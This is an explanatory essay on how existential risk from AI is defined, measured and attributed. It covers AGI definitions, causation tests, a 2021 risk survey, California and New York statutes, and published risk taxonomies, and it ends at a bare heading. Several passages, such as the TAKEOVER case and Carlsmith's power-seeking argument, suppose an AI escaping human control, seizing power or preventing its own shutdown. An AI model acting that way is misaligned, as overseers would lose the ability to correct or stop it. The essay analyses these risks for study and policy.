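# What counts as existential risk from AGI, and what as risk from narrow AI or from many AI systems

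## What do "existential risk", "AGI" and "narrow AI" mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future in some other way. People who study the subject, and many who build AI systems, often express it as a single percentage, but two people who both say "10%" may be counting different events. Suppose one puts 10% on an AI system escaping human control and seizing power, and counts nothing else. The other puts 4% on that event, 3% on a dictatorship that AI makes permanent and 3% on a pandemic that somebody engineers with AI tools, for the same total. The first person's estimate of the risk of AI takeover is two and a half times the second's.

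Comparing such numbers requires knowing which outcomes count as existential, which systems count as the relevant kind of AI, and how closely the system must be linked to the outcome. Of these, the meaning of "existential" is the most settled, though people still disagree about it.

### Existential catastrophe

Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and the risk is the chance of it. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, groups these catastrophes by the lasting state they leave the world in: extinction, where no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, where civilisation is gone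 for good; and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can undo.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as human extinction alone, but rejects this definition. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anybody does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. The definition also leaves out futures that Bostrom thinks are comparably serious, because in them too humanity would lose nearly everything it might have achieved.

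A collapse of civilisation counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is unrecoverable. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it might still fall short of the definition because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom says that one might expect a collapsed civilisation to recover eventually, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why it would not. Estimates of existential risk from wars and pandemics depend heavily on whether civilisation would recover, which a forecast of deaths alone does not settle.

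Dystopia covers the outcomes that AI researchers worry about most after extinction. Humans may survive, even in comfort, but permanently lose any say over their future, which is usually called disempowerment. Whether this is an existential catastrophe is partly a value judgement, so Carlsmith (2021) makes it a separate premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long analysis of the argument for worrying about AI. One premise is that AI systems would disempower more or less all of humanity, and another is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that systems beyond human control impose on people, and does not assume that humans should always keep power.

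By "humanity", Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, because our descendants might change themselves beyond biological recognition without anything having gone wrong. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a similar proviso from Ord, who would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. If AI systems killed every human and went on to build their own civilisation, Bostrom's definition, read literally, would not count this as extinction, since intelligent life that began on Earth would still exist. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether the machines' civilisation was worth having. An estimate of "human extinction" in the biological sense avoids this problem, but it would also count a voluntary and welcome change of species.

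### AGI and its neighbours

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as playing Go or designing proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human level or better. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, do many kinds of task, whether or not they count as AGI.

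That rough version simplifies the working definition from a 2023 essay contest that asked, among other things, about existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) use "AGI" for AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all such tasks at roughly human cost or less. A system that matched human work at a hundred times the price would therefore not qualify. The system doesn't need to be able to do all the tasks already, as long as it can be quickly and affordably trained to do them. They call AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely", and they welcomed essays about related concepts because their real interest was in the threat.

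Others define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes independence from human direction part of the definition. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post about a new model from Anthropic, requires only that an AI be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The post acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs.

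Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, not by what the system is like. Carlsmith, following Holden Karnofsky, uses the term to mean AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He points out that the term doesn't help forecast catastrophe, because AI progress that disempowered all humans would be transformative by definition, and so the term already includes the outcome to be forecast.

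Carlsmith's own proposal is the "APS" system, after three properties.

*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The "system" may be many smaller systems working together.

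*Agentic planning* means that a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model that merely writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, because it is not choosing its output to advance an objective of its own.

A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

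Carlsmith made these conditions weaker than those for AGI. He accepts that some APS systems might not be very threatening, because he hasn't heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger and doubts that one exists.

### Three scales

The definitions differ in how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and how independently it pursues objectives.

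| Term | Generality | Capability | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | one kind of task | any | any |
| General-purpose model | many kinds of task | any | any |
| AGI, 2023 contest wording | nearly all valuable tasks, after training | roughly human cost or less | unspecified |
| AGI, OpenAI charter wording | most economically valuable work | above human | high |
| AGI, computer-work wording | most intellectual tasks on a computer | level with most experts | unspecified |
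| APS system | some tasks that bring power | above the best humans | plans, with strategic awareness |
| Transformative AI | unspecified | enough to transform the world | unspecified |

Real systems can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser observes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AlphaGo is very narrow, but it plays better than the best humans and ranks high on the third scale because it plans. By contrast, Carlsmith names translation and protein classification as tasks that do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance he knew in 2021.

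So "AGI or narrow AI" is a poor way to divide dangerous systems from the rest. It covers only the generality scale and leaves out the other two, where much of the danger may lie. An APS system could still be very bad at most human jobs. Several narrow systems joined together might also count as an APS system, if the combination planned and had the required awareness. Carlsmith also objects that the contrast confuses being able to *learn* many tasks with being able to *perform* them. The contest definition raises this problem because it uses the phrase "can be trained to".

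### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and no generally accepted test exists.

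Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up, which does not. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

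Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra doesn't meet the conventional definitions. He and Miles Brundage had earlier drawn up ten tasks, of which a system should complete at least eight to give strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The list is one of many proposals and has no official standing. One Useful Thing uses a milder definition, limited to tasks done on a computer, and judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, expert in some tasks and well behind people in parts of others.

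Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that AGI arrived with language models. He and Peter Norvig made the same claim in 2023, because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks the models do not yet qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Both descriptions of the models can be true, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth and Bach about efficiency in learning. They disagree about what "AGI" means, and no benchmark score can settle that.

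For risk estimates the choice has consequences, because many estimates are conditional: they give the chance of catastrophe *if* AGI arrives. Take somebody who thinks there is a 50% chance that machines able to do nearly all valuable work will exist by 2070, a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by then if they do, and no chance of an AI catastrophe if they do not. With AGI in the demanding sense, her conditional estimate is 20%. If she adopts Agüera y Arcas's sense, the condition holds already, and her estimate "given AGI" becomes

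0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%.

The figure has halved only because she now defines AGI differently. A demanding definition can also exclude some catastrophes from the estimate. If a weaker system causes a catastrophe that stops AGI from ever being built, an estimate of the risk conditional on AGI being built doesn't count it. Forecasters have partly responded by naming narrower milestones. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who debate timelines are talking about different things, and distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task.

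### Ways for AI to be involved

There remains the link between the system and the catastrophe, for which the literature has four common labels.

- Loss of control: AI systems act against human intentions and humans can no longer correct or stop them.
- Misuse: people deliberately use an AI system to do harm.
- Accident: an AI system fails to behave as its designers or operators intended, and the failure does harm that nobody wanted.
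- Structural risk: AI changes incentives and institutions in a harmful way, without any one malfunction or malicious user.

The labels overlap, since loss of control may well begin as an accident. Carlsmith treats it separately because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas the results of an ordinary accident, such as nuclear contamination, can be hard to clean up but stay passive.

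Seven invented cases test the limits of all these terms. The damage in each is assumed to be permanent, so each is an existential catastrophe and the only question is what part AI played. In the sixth case, "aligned" describes an AI whose objectives match what humans intend.

- TAKEOVER: one AGI escapes human direction and seizes power.
- ECONOMY: many AI systems, each doing what its owner asked, run an economy that no longer supports humans.
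- PANDEMIC: people use a narrow biological design tool to make a pathogen, and release it.
- FALSE ALARM: an AI warning system errs, and humans launch nuclear weapons.
- DICTATOR: a small group rules permanently through obedient AGI.
- MISSED RESCUE: a nuclear war breaks out that an aligned AGI, which nobody ever built, would have prevented.
- SHUTDOWN: our world is a computer simulation, and whoever runs it stops it because humans built AGI.

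## When is a catastrophe caused by AI?

In most of the seven cases, AI is only one of several things required for the catastrophe. PANDEMIC also needs people who want to release a pathogen, and FALSE ALARM needs nuclear weapons on standby and a leader who believes the warning. Lawyers, computer scientists and epidemiologists have developed different tests for identifying causes in situations like these. The tests mostly give the same result for TAKEOVER but differ on the other cases.

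### Two tests from the law

Under the but-for test, AI is a cause of a catastrophe if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. TAKEOVER passes, and FALSE ALARM passes if the humans launched because of the warning. PANDEMIC passes only if the people who made the pathogen could not have made it without the design tool. If the tool merely saved them time, AI is not a cause by this test, even though an AI system designed the pathogen.

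The test also counts too many things as causes. FALSE ALARM would not have happened without the discovery of nuclear fission, or without the leader's grandparents. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, which in law means roughly that the harm was a foreseeable enough result of the act for liability to be fair. In discussions of AI risk, the phrase tends to mean, more simply, the last decisive step before the harm.

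By that standard, the human decision to launch causes the catastrophe in FALSE ALARM, and the release of the pathogen causes the one in PANDEMIC, so AI is the cause of neither. AI may not even count as the cause in TAKEOVER. If the escaped AGI seizes power by spreading a virus, the virus is the last step, and only the word "decisive" allows us to treat the AGI that chose it as the cause.

ECONOMY has no last step. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. Both tests have trouble with accumulative catastrophes. Society might still cross the thresholds without any one AI system, so no single system passes the but-for test, although AI as a whole does. The proximate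 cause test works even less well, because the last disruption may have been no more important than the rest.

### When there is a backup

The but-for test has a well-known flaw. Suppose, in a variation on PANDEMIC, that a second group had bred a similar pathogen by older methods and would have released it a week later if the first group had not acted. Humanity would have died either way, so by the but-for test the AI-designed pathogen did not cause the extinction, even though it killed everyone and the second group's pathogen was never released.

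The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" for cases like this. It starts from a model made up of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold these at the values they actually took and change the event, the outcome no longer happens.
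3. No smaller part of the event would be enough to meet the second condition.

For the two groups, let A = 1 if the first group releases its pathogen, B = 1 if the second group has one ready, R = 1 if the second group releases it, and C = 1 if the catastrophe happens. The equations are

R = B and not A,  
C = A or R.

The actual values are A = 1, B = 1, R = 0 and C = 1. The but-for test fails because setting only A to 0 makes R = 1, so C stays at 1. But if we hold R at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0, C becomes 0, so the first group's release is a cause. The second group's readiness is not a cause, because when A = 1 the catastrophe happens whatever the value of B.

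Suppose both groups release pathogens on the same day, and either pathogen would have been enough. Under the 2015 definition, neither release is a cause on its own. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, each release is a cause by itself, because that definition lets us suppose that the other group did not release its pathogen, even though it did.

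Absences are harder to handle. A causal model of MISSED RESCUE could include the variable "someone builds an aligned AGI", with the value 0. Changing it to 1 prevents the war, so the absence of AGI is a cause of the war. But so is the absence of anything else that would have prevented it, such as a friendly alien fleet. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later proposed ranking possible situations by how normal they are, so that an abnormal event or absence counts as a better cause than a normal one. Whether MISSED RESCUE has anything to do with AI then depends on whether building the AGI would have been normal. If governments had promised to build it and then broken the promise, its absence would look much more like a cause.

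Actual causation is better suited to explaining a past catastrophe than to forecasting one, because it applies to events that have already happened and requires an agreed causal model. People who choose different variables for the model can reach different answers. A forecaster could still use actual causation by imagining many possible futures and estimating how often AI is an actual cause of the catastrophes in them.

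### Component causes and risk factors

Epidemiologists are used to outcomes that require several conditions at once. In *Causes* (1976), Kenneth Rothman defined a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together make a disease inevitable. Each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease can have many sufficient causes, and only a condition that belongs to all of them is necessary.

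One sufficient cause of PANDEMIC might consist of the AI design tool, a laboratory, somebody with the skill to use the tool, an intention to kill, and a health system that detects the outbreak too late. Another might include a more talented biologist instead of the tool. AI is then a component of one route to the catastrophe but not of the other, and saying so is more informative than answering "yes" or "no" to whether AI caused it. Removing any component blocks every route that contains it, so there are several places to intervene.

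Ord applies a related idea to existential risk in *The Precipice*. He usually sorts risks by their principal cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI, but he also wants to be able to ask about things that cut across these categories. He borrowed the approach from research on the global burden of disease, which divides ill health into cancer, heart attacks and so on, but also estimates how much of it would go away if nobody smoked. An existential risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could be a catastrophe itself. Its contribution is

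Pr(catastrophe, with the factor as it stands) − Pr(catastrophe, with the factor at its minimum).

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that something like a tenth of this would disappear if we knew no such war would occur. That is about 1.7 percentage points, which would make great-power war a larger contributor than most individual risks, and than all natural risks combined. He stresses that the guess is imprecise.

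A contribution like this combines several mechanisms. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) separates three: tension between the powers makes other risks worse even without fighting, a war destroys humanity directly, or a war leaves a weakened civilisation that something else then destroys. The post puts the chance of an extinction-level war before 2100 at 0.1% to 1%, but the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1% to 2%. The second estimate leaves out the effects of tension, which the writer was too uncertain about to model. The writer says the probabilities aren't robust, but counting only direct extinction would give a noticeably smaller number.

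AI can be both an existential risk, because it could seize power, and a risk factor, because it could make a nuclear war more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should cover systems well short of AGI, including those that already existed. They can be included as risk factors without claiming that a recommendation algorithm, for example, could seize power.

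The weakness of Ord's measure is that it doesn't limit the total of the contributions. "Humanity doesn't take existential risk seriously enough" is a valid risk factor, and its contribution could be nearly as large as all existential risk. But most of its effect would come through AI and pandemics, so it isn't an alternative to them. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum discussion, includes a suggestion, drawing on Pearl, that causes are things somebody could manipulate, so what counts as an outside factor depends on what one is trying to change. Someone working on biological risk treats great-power conflict as background, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might treat bioterrorism that way.

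### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study earthquakes and floods divide a danger up in another way. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, carry their scheme over to existential risk:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that lets the harm take hold, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that collapse when shaken are a vulnerability, and putting them on a fault line is exposure. Liu and colleagues think that research on existential risk has concentrated on hazards big enough to destroy humanity by themselves. Catastrophe doesn't require such a hazard, because a small shock can also bring down a fragile civilisation.

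AI can appear anywhere in this formula. In TAKEOVER it is the hazard. In FALSE ALARM the nuclear weapons are the hazard, and an unreliable AI warning system would worsen a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues list a nuclear posture that depends on fallible early warning as an *intended* vulnerability, one that a state keeps because it strengthens deterrence. MISSED RESCUE would fit their class of *passive* vulnerabilities, which exist because nobody has built a defence. One of their examples is the lack of an asteroid defence programme, which few people would describe as a risk from asteroid-defence technology.

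A single AI system can also reduce some risks while increasing others. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance might help stop rogue groups from engineering a pandemic, but that it might also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, and might destabilize nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons that were once safely hidden.

The formula is too schematic to calculate with, since there are no agreed units for vulnerability or exposure. But because it multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, there is no risk if any one of them is zero. One could therefore truthfully attribute all of the risk to each of them.

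### Dividing ten points of risk

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the amount of risk attributed to AI. Suppose the total existential risk over some period is 10 percentage points and comes from three separate routes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume closing one route doesn't change the risk from the others.

| Route | Risk |
|---|---|
| Needs AI, but no pathogen | 4 points |
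| Needs a pathogen, but no AI | 3 points |
| Needs both | 3 points |

Removing AI would prevent the first and third routes, so under the but-for test AI accounts for 4 + 3 = 7 points. Removing dangerous pathogens would prevent the second and third, so pathogens account for 3 + 3 = 6. These are 70% and 60% of the total, and they add up to 130% because the third route is counted twice.

The 3 points that need both AI and a pathogen belong in both sums, because removing either would prevent them. Epidemiologists see the same overlap in phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body can't break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. The damage requires both the genetic defect and phenylalanine in the diet, so 100% of it is attributable to genes and 100% to food. It would be a mistake to add the shares together and conclude that removing AI and pathogens would prevent 13 points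 of risk out of 10.

If a pathogen is the last step on the shared route, assigning risk by proximate cause gives AI 4 points and pathogens 6. The total is 10, but pathogens get all 3 points from the shared route, which would not exist without AI. Splitting the shared route equally gives AI 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 points and pathogens 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, which also total 10. With two causes, this split matches the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

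| Rule | AI | Pathogens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Proximate cause, pathogen last | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Equal split | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The right rule depends on why someone wants the number. A government that wants to know how much safer the world would be without dangerous AI needs the but-for figure of 7, and the figure of 4 would badly mislead it. An agency that screens orders for synthetic DNA is trying to stop the last step, so it could affect only the 6 points that pass through a pathogen, however the catastrophe began.

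The equal split is useful for a chart whose slices must add up to 100%, or for dividing a bill between two departments. But it doesn't predict the effect of any action, and no policy in the example would reduce risk by 5.5 points. The split is based on a convention about fairness and doesn't describe how pathogens and AI work.

Rothman's list of components is more useful than any of these totals for deciding where to intervene. Actual causation is a separate question about who or what brought about a particular disaster. The answer can help any survivors assign blame and punishment.

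### Without what?

The 7 points in the example assume a world without AI that is otherwise the same. But "without AI" may mean that nobody has any AI, that nobody has AGI but narrower systems still exist, or that people have governed AI much better. The table applies the but-for test to the seven cases using each of these baselines. In the last column, better governance can include building an aligned AGI that would not otherwise exist.

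| Case | Compared with no AI at all | Compared with no AGI | Compared with better-governed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKEOVER | cause | cause | cause |
| ECONOMY | cause | cause only if the systems amount to AGI | cause |
| PANDEMIC | cause if the makers needed the tool | not a cause | cause if controls on the tool would have stopped them |
| FALSE ALARM | cause if the warning led to the launch | not a cause | cause if better testing or rules would have stopped it |
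| DICTATOR | cause | cause | cause |
| MISSED RESCUE | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| SHUTDOWN | cause | cause | cause only if better governance meant not building AGI |

Only TAKEOVER and DICTATOR get the same answer under every baseline. The no-AGI baseline is the natural one for estimating "risk from AGI", and it excludes PANDEMIC and FALSE ALARM. The better-governance baseline includes both, as well as MISSED RESCUE, in which no AI system did anything.

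The imagined world without AI may also differ in other ways. In the ten-point example, removing AI left 3 points of risk. But if AI-designed vaccines had also been preventing another 2 points of risk from disease, a world without AI would carry 5 points, and the but-for contribution of AI would be 5 instead of 7. Both numbers are defensible, since 7 is the risk that runs through AI and 5 is the net effect of having it. An estimate that isn't labelled as one or the other leaves out whatever good the technology does. Ord recognises a similar complication for risk factors, because some variables raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another.

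### The 2021 survey

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) shows what can happen when the baseline is very wide. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to know which routes to catastrophe the AI safety field found most likely. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and got 75 responses (56%).

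Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then give a probability for each of these scenarios:

- *Superintelligence*: a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- *Influence-seeking*: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, so that humans die out or permanently lose all influence.
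- *Easily measured goals*: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- *War*: developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, which ends in existential catastrophe.
- *Misuse*: one or more actors deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war.
- *Other scenarios*.

The median answers for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18%, with 25% for "other". Despite these similar averages, respondents disagreed widely about how likely each scenario was. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios no more than 10% each. For *Superintelligence*, the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median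 confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6.

The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, in which powerful misaligned systems take control of the future. So even specialists in AI safety put about half of the probability on something else. Since their first year in the field, 69% of them had lowered their estimate for *Superintelligence*, though Clarke and colleagues point out that some may have done so only because they came to expect another catastrophe first.

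Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the unpublished full paper, reports that the survey's median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. The median was about 5% for the next 50 years, and about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. These estimates differ because they use different baselines, and the lower figures assume safety work that people have yet to do. All the respondents had already chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so the numbers don't represent AI researchers in general.

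The survey defined an existential catastrophe "due to AI" as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have escaped by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included catastrophes that AI causes directly, those for which AI is a necessary risk factor, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

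This is the but-for test with the widest baseline in the table, since it compares the outcome with any better way of handling AI. A reader who commented on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that a case like MISSED RESCUE, which the reader set in 2050, would therefore technically count as a catastrophe due to AI.

The survey's designers replied that they had intended to include such cases, but agreed that their instructions should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. The designers guessed that most people hadn't thought of the possibility and that the ambiguity hadn't distorted the results much, though they admitted it was hard to tell.

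Another reader objected more strongly that too much AI and too little AI are different problems. A single probability covering both doesn't help anyone decide what to do, the reader argued, because it could be a reason to shut down AI research or to put more money into it. The designers thought it reasonable to combine the two, because in both cases humanity could have avoided catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. They accepted that the answers wouldn't show which decisions to make, but said they had only been asking what goes wrong.

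The objection seems right if the result is read as a measure of danger. Suppose nuclear war and natural pandemics carry 5 percentage points of existential risk with no AI involved, and an aligned AGI, built in time, would prevent 4 of them. Under the survey's definition, these 4 points are risk "due to AI". A respondent who expects AGI to prevent more existential risk therefore has to report more risk "due to AI", even if she thinks AI will never harm anyone.

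The *War* scenario had a tighter definition that combined both legal tests. It required that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI, and that deliberate human actions, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, were its proximate cause. The war in MISSED RESCUE did not depend on developments in AI, so a respondent who wanted to count it would have had to put it under "other". The published results don't show how much of that 20% it accounts for.

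### What lawmakers chose

Legislators need a causal test that a company can apply before any harm occurs. Their laws so far cover catastrophic harm, which can fall far short of existential harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" from frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

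The phrase doesn't require the model to be the last step in causing the harm, or the harm to have been impossible without the model. One incident the law covers is a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which a human would normally release. In the ten-point example, the shared 3 points would therefore count as risk from AI. But the law also has an exclusion that works rather like a but-for test. Information from a model doesn't count if it is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

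Most of the seven cases would still fall outside SB 53 or fit it badly. The biological design tool in PANDEMIC is narrow, so it isn't a frontier model. ECONOMY has no single incident, and MISSED RESCUE has no model that could have contributed to the catastrophe.

New York's legislature used different wording in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model, if at least 100 people were killed or seriously injured or the damage reached $1 billion. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, that person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions had to be able to prevent or reduce the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with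 legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's SB 53, which is therefore probably a better guide to the final act's causal test than New York's original wording.

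## How do published classifications divide the pathways?

A causal test can identify the catastrophes that AI helps cause, and researchers have published many schemes for classifying them. Some schemes sort by what somebody intended, others by who was accountable, how capable the AI was, when it became dangerous, or how directly AI caused the final harm. So a percentage for "misuse" or "misalignment" has a definite meaning only within a particular scheme.

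### Intent and structure

People who write about AI risk often split it into accidents and misuse. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 article that this split neglects the indirect effects of technology. They added a "structural" perspective, which looks at how AI changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. For example, AI might make it harder to tell an aggressive state from a defensive one, or make a competition look more like winner-take-all. They meant this perspective to complement the other two, so one event can be both an accident and the result of bad incentives.

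Google DeepMind's researchers later made structure a category of its own. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- *Misuse*: a user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is very broad here, and covers a harmful bias that the system learned in training.
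- *Mistakes*: an AI system's outputs directly cause harm, but the system did not know that they would.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each calls for different countermeasures. A developer can restrict a malicious user's access, and can treat a misaligned system like an untrusted employee. Ordinary testing should catch most mistakes, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a single developer can't supply, so the plan leaves out both. That is reasonable for a company choosing what technical research to do, but anyone who took the plan for a complete list of AI risks would miss ECONOMY.

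Their definition of structural risk is a but-for test, which works poorly when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose a rushed laboratory builds the AGI in TAKEOVER while a rival is a month away from releasing a system with the same flaw. Aligning the first system would only have delayed the catastrophe, so TAKEOVER fits the definition of structural risk as well as that of misalignment.

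DICTATOR can fall outside all four areas. If the small group that rules through obedient AGI is also the company that built it, the AGI is doing what its developer wants, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a mistake either, and it isn't structural if one person could have prevented it by changing their mind. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas can overlap and don't cover every risk.

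### Accountability, and the intent to kill

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms by what the people who created the technology expected and wanted. They cover harm to whole societies, which need not be existential. Their method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and ask questions whose answers together cover every way it could come about. Given that AI technology has precipitated such a harm, they ask:

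1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
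5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell wanted a classification that would reveal neglected risks and suggest what to do about them. Most earlier research on extreme risks had focused on a single misaligned system, so they begin with harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. Their real-life example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

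Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar tree to classify "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill and, if so, whether a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system had that intent. They illustrate each category with a story because they were writing for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask, "But how?" They leave out extinction through falling birth rates and futures in which humans survive but lose power.

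Critch and Tsimerman count an event as intentional omnicide if someone intended to kill some people and nearly everybody died as a result. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also guilty of murdering any bystanders killed in the attack. The war in FALSE ALARM would be intentional omnicide by a state if it killed nearly everyone, even though the launch was based on an error. The AI's part in the war is closest to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake.

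### The AI's history and its level

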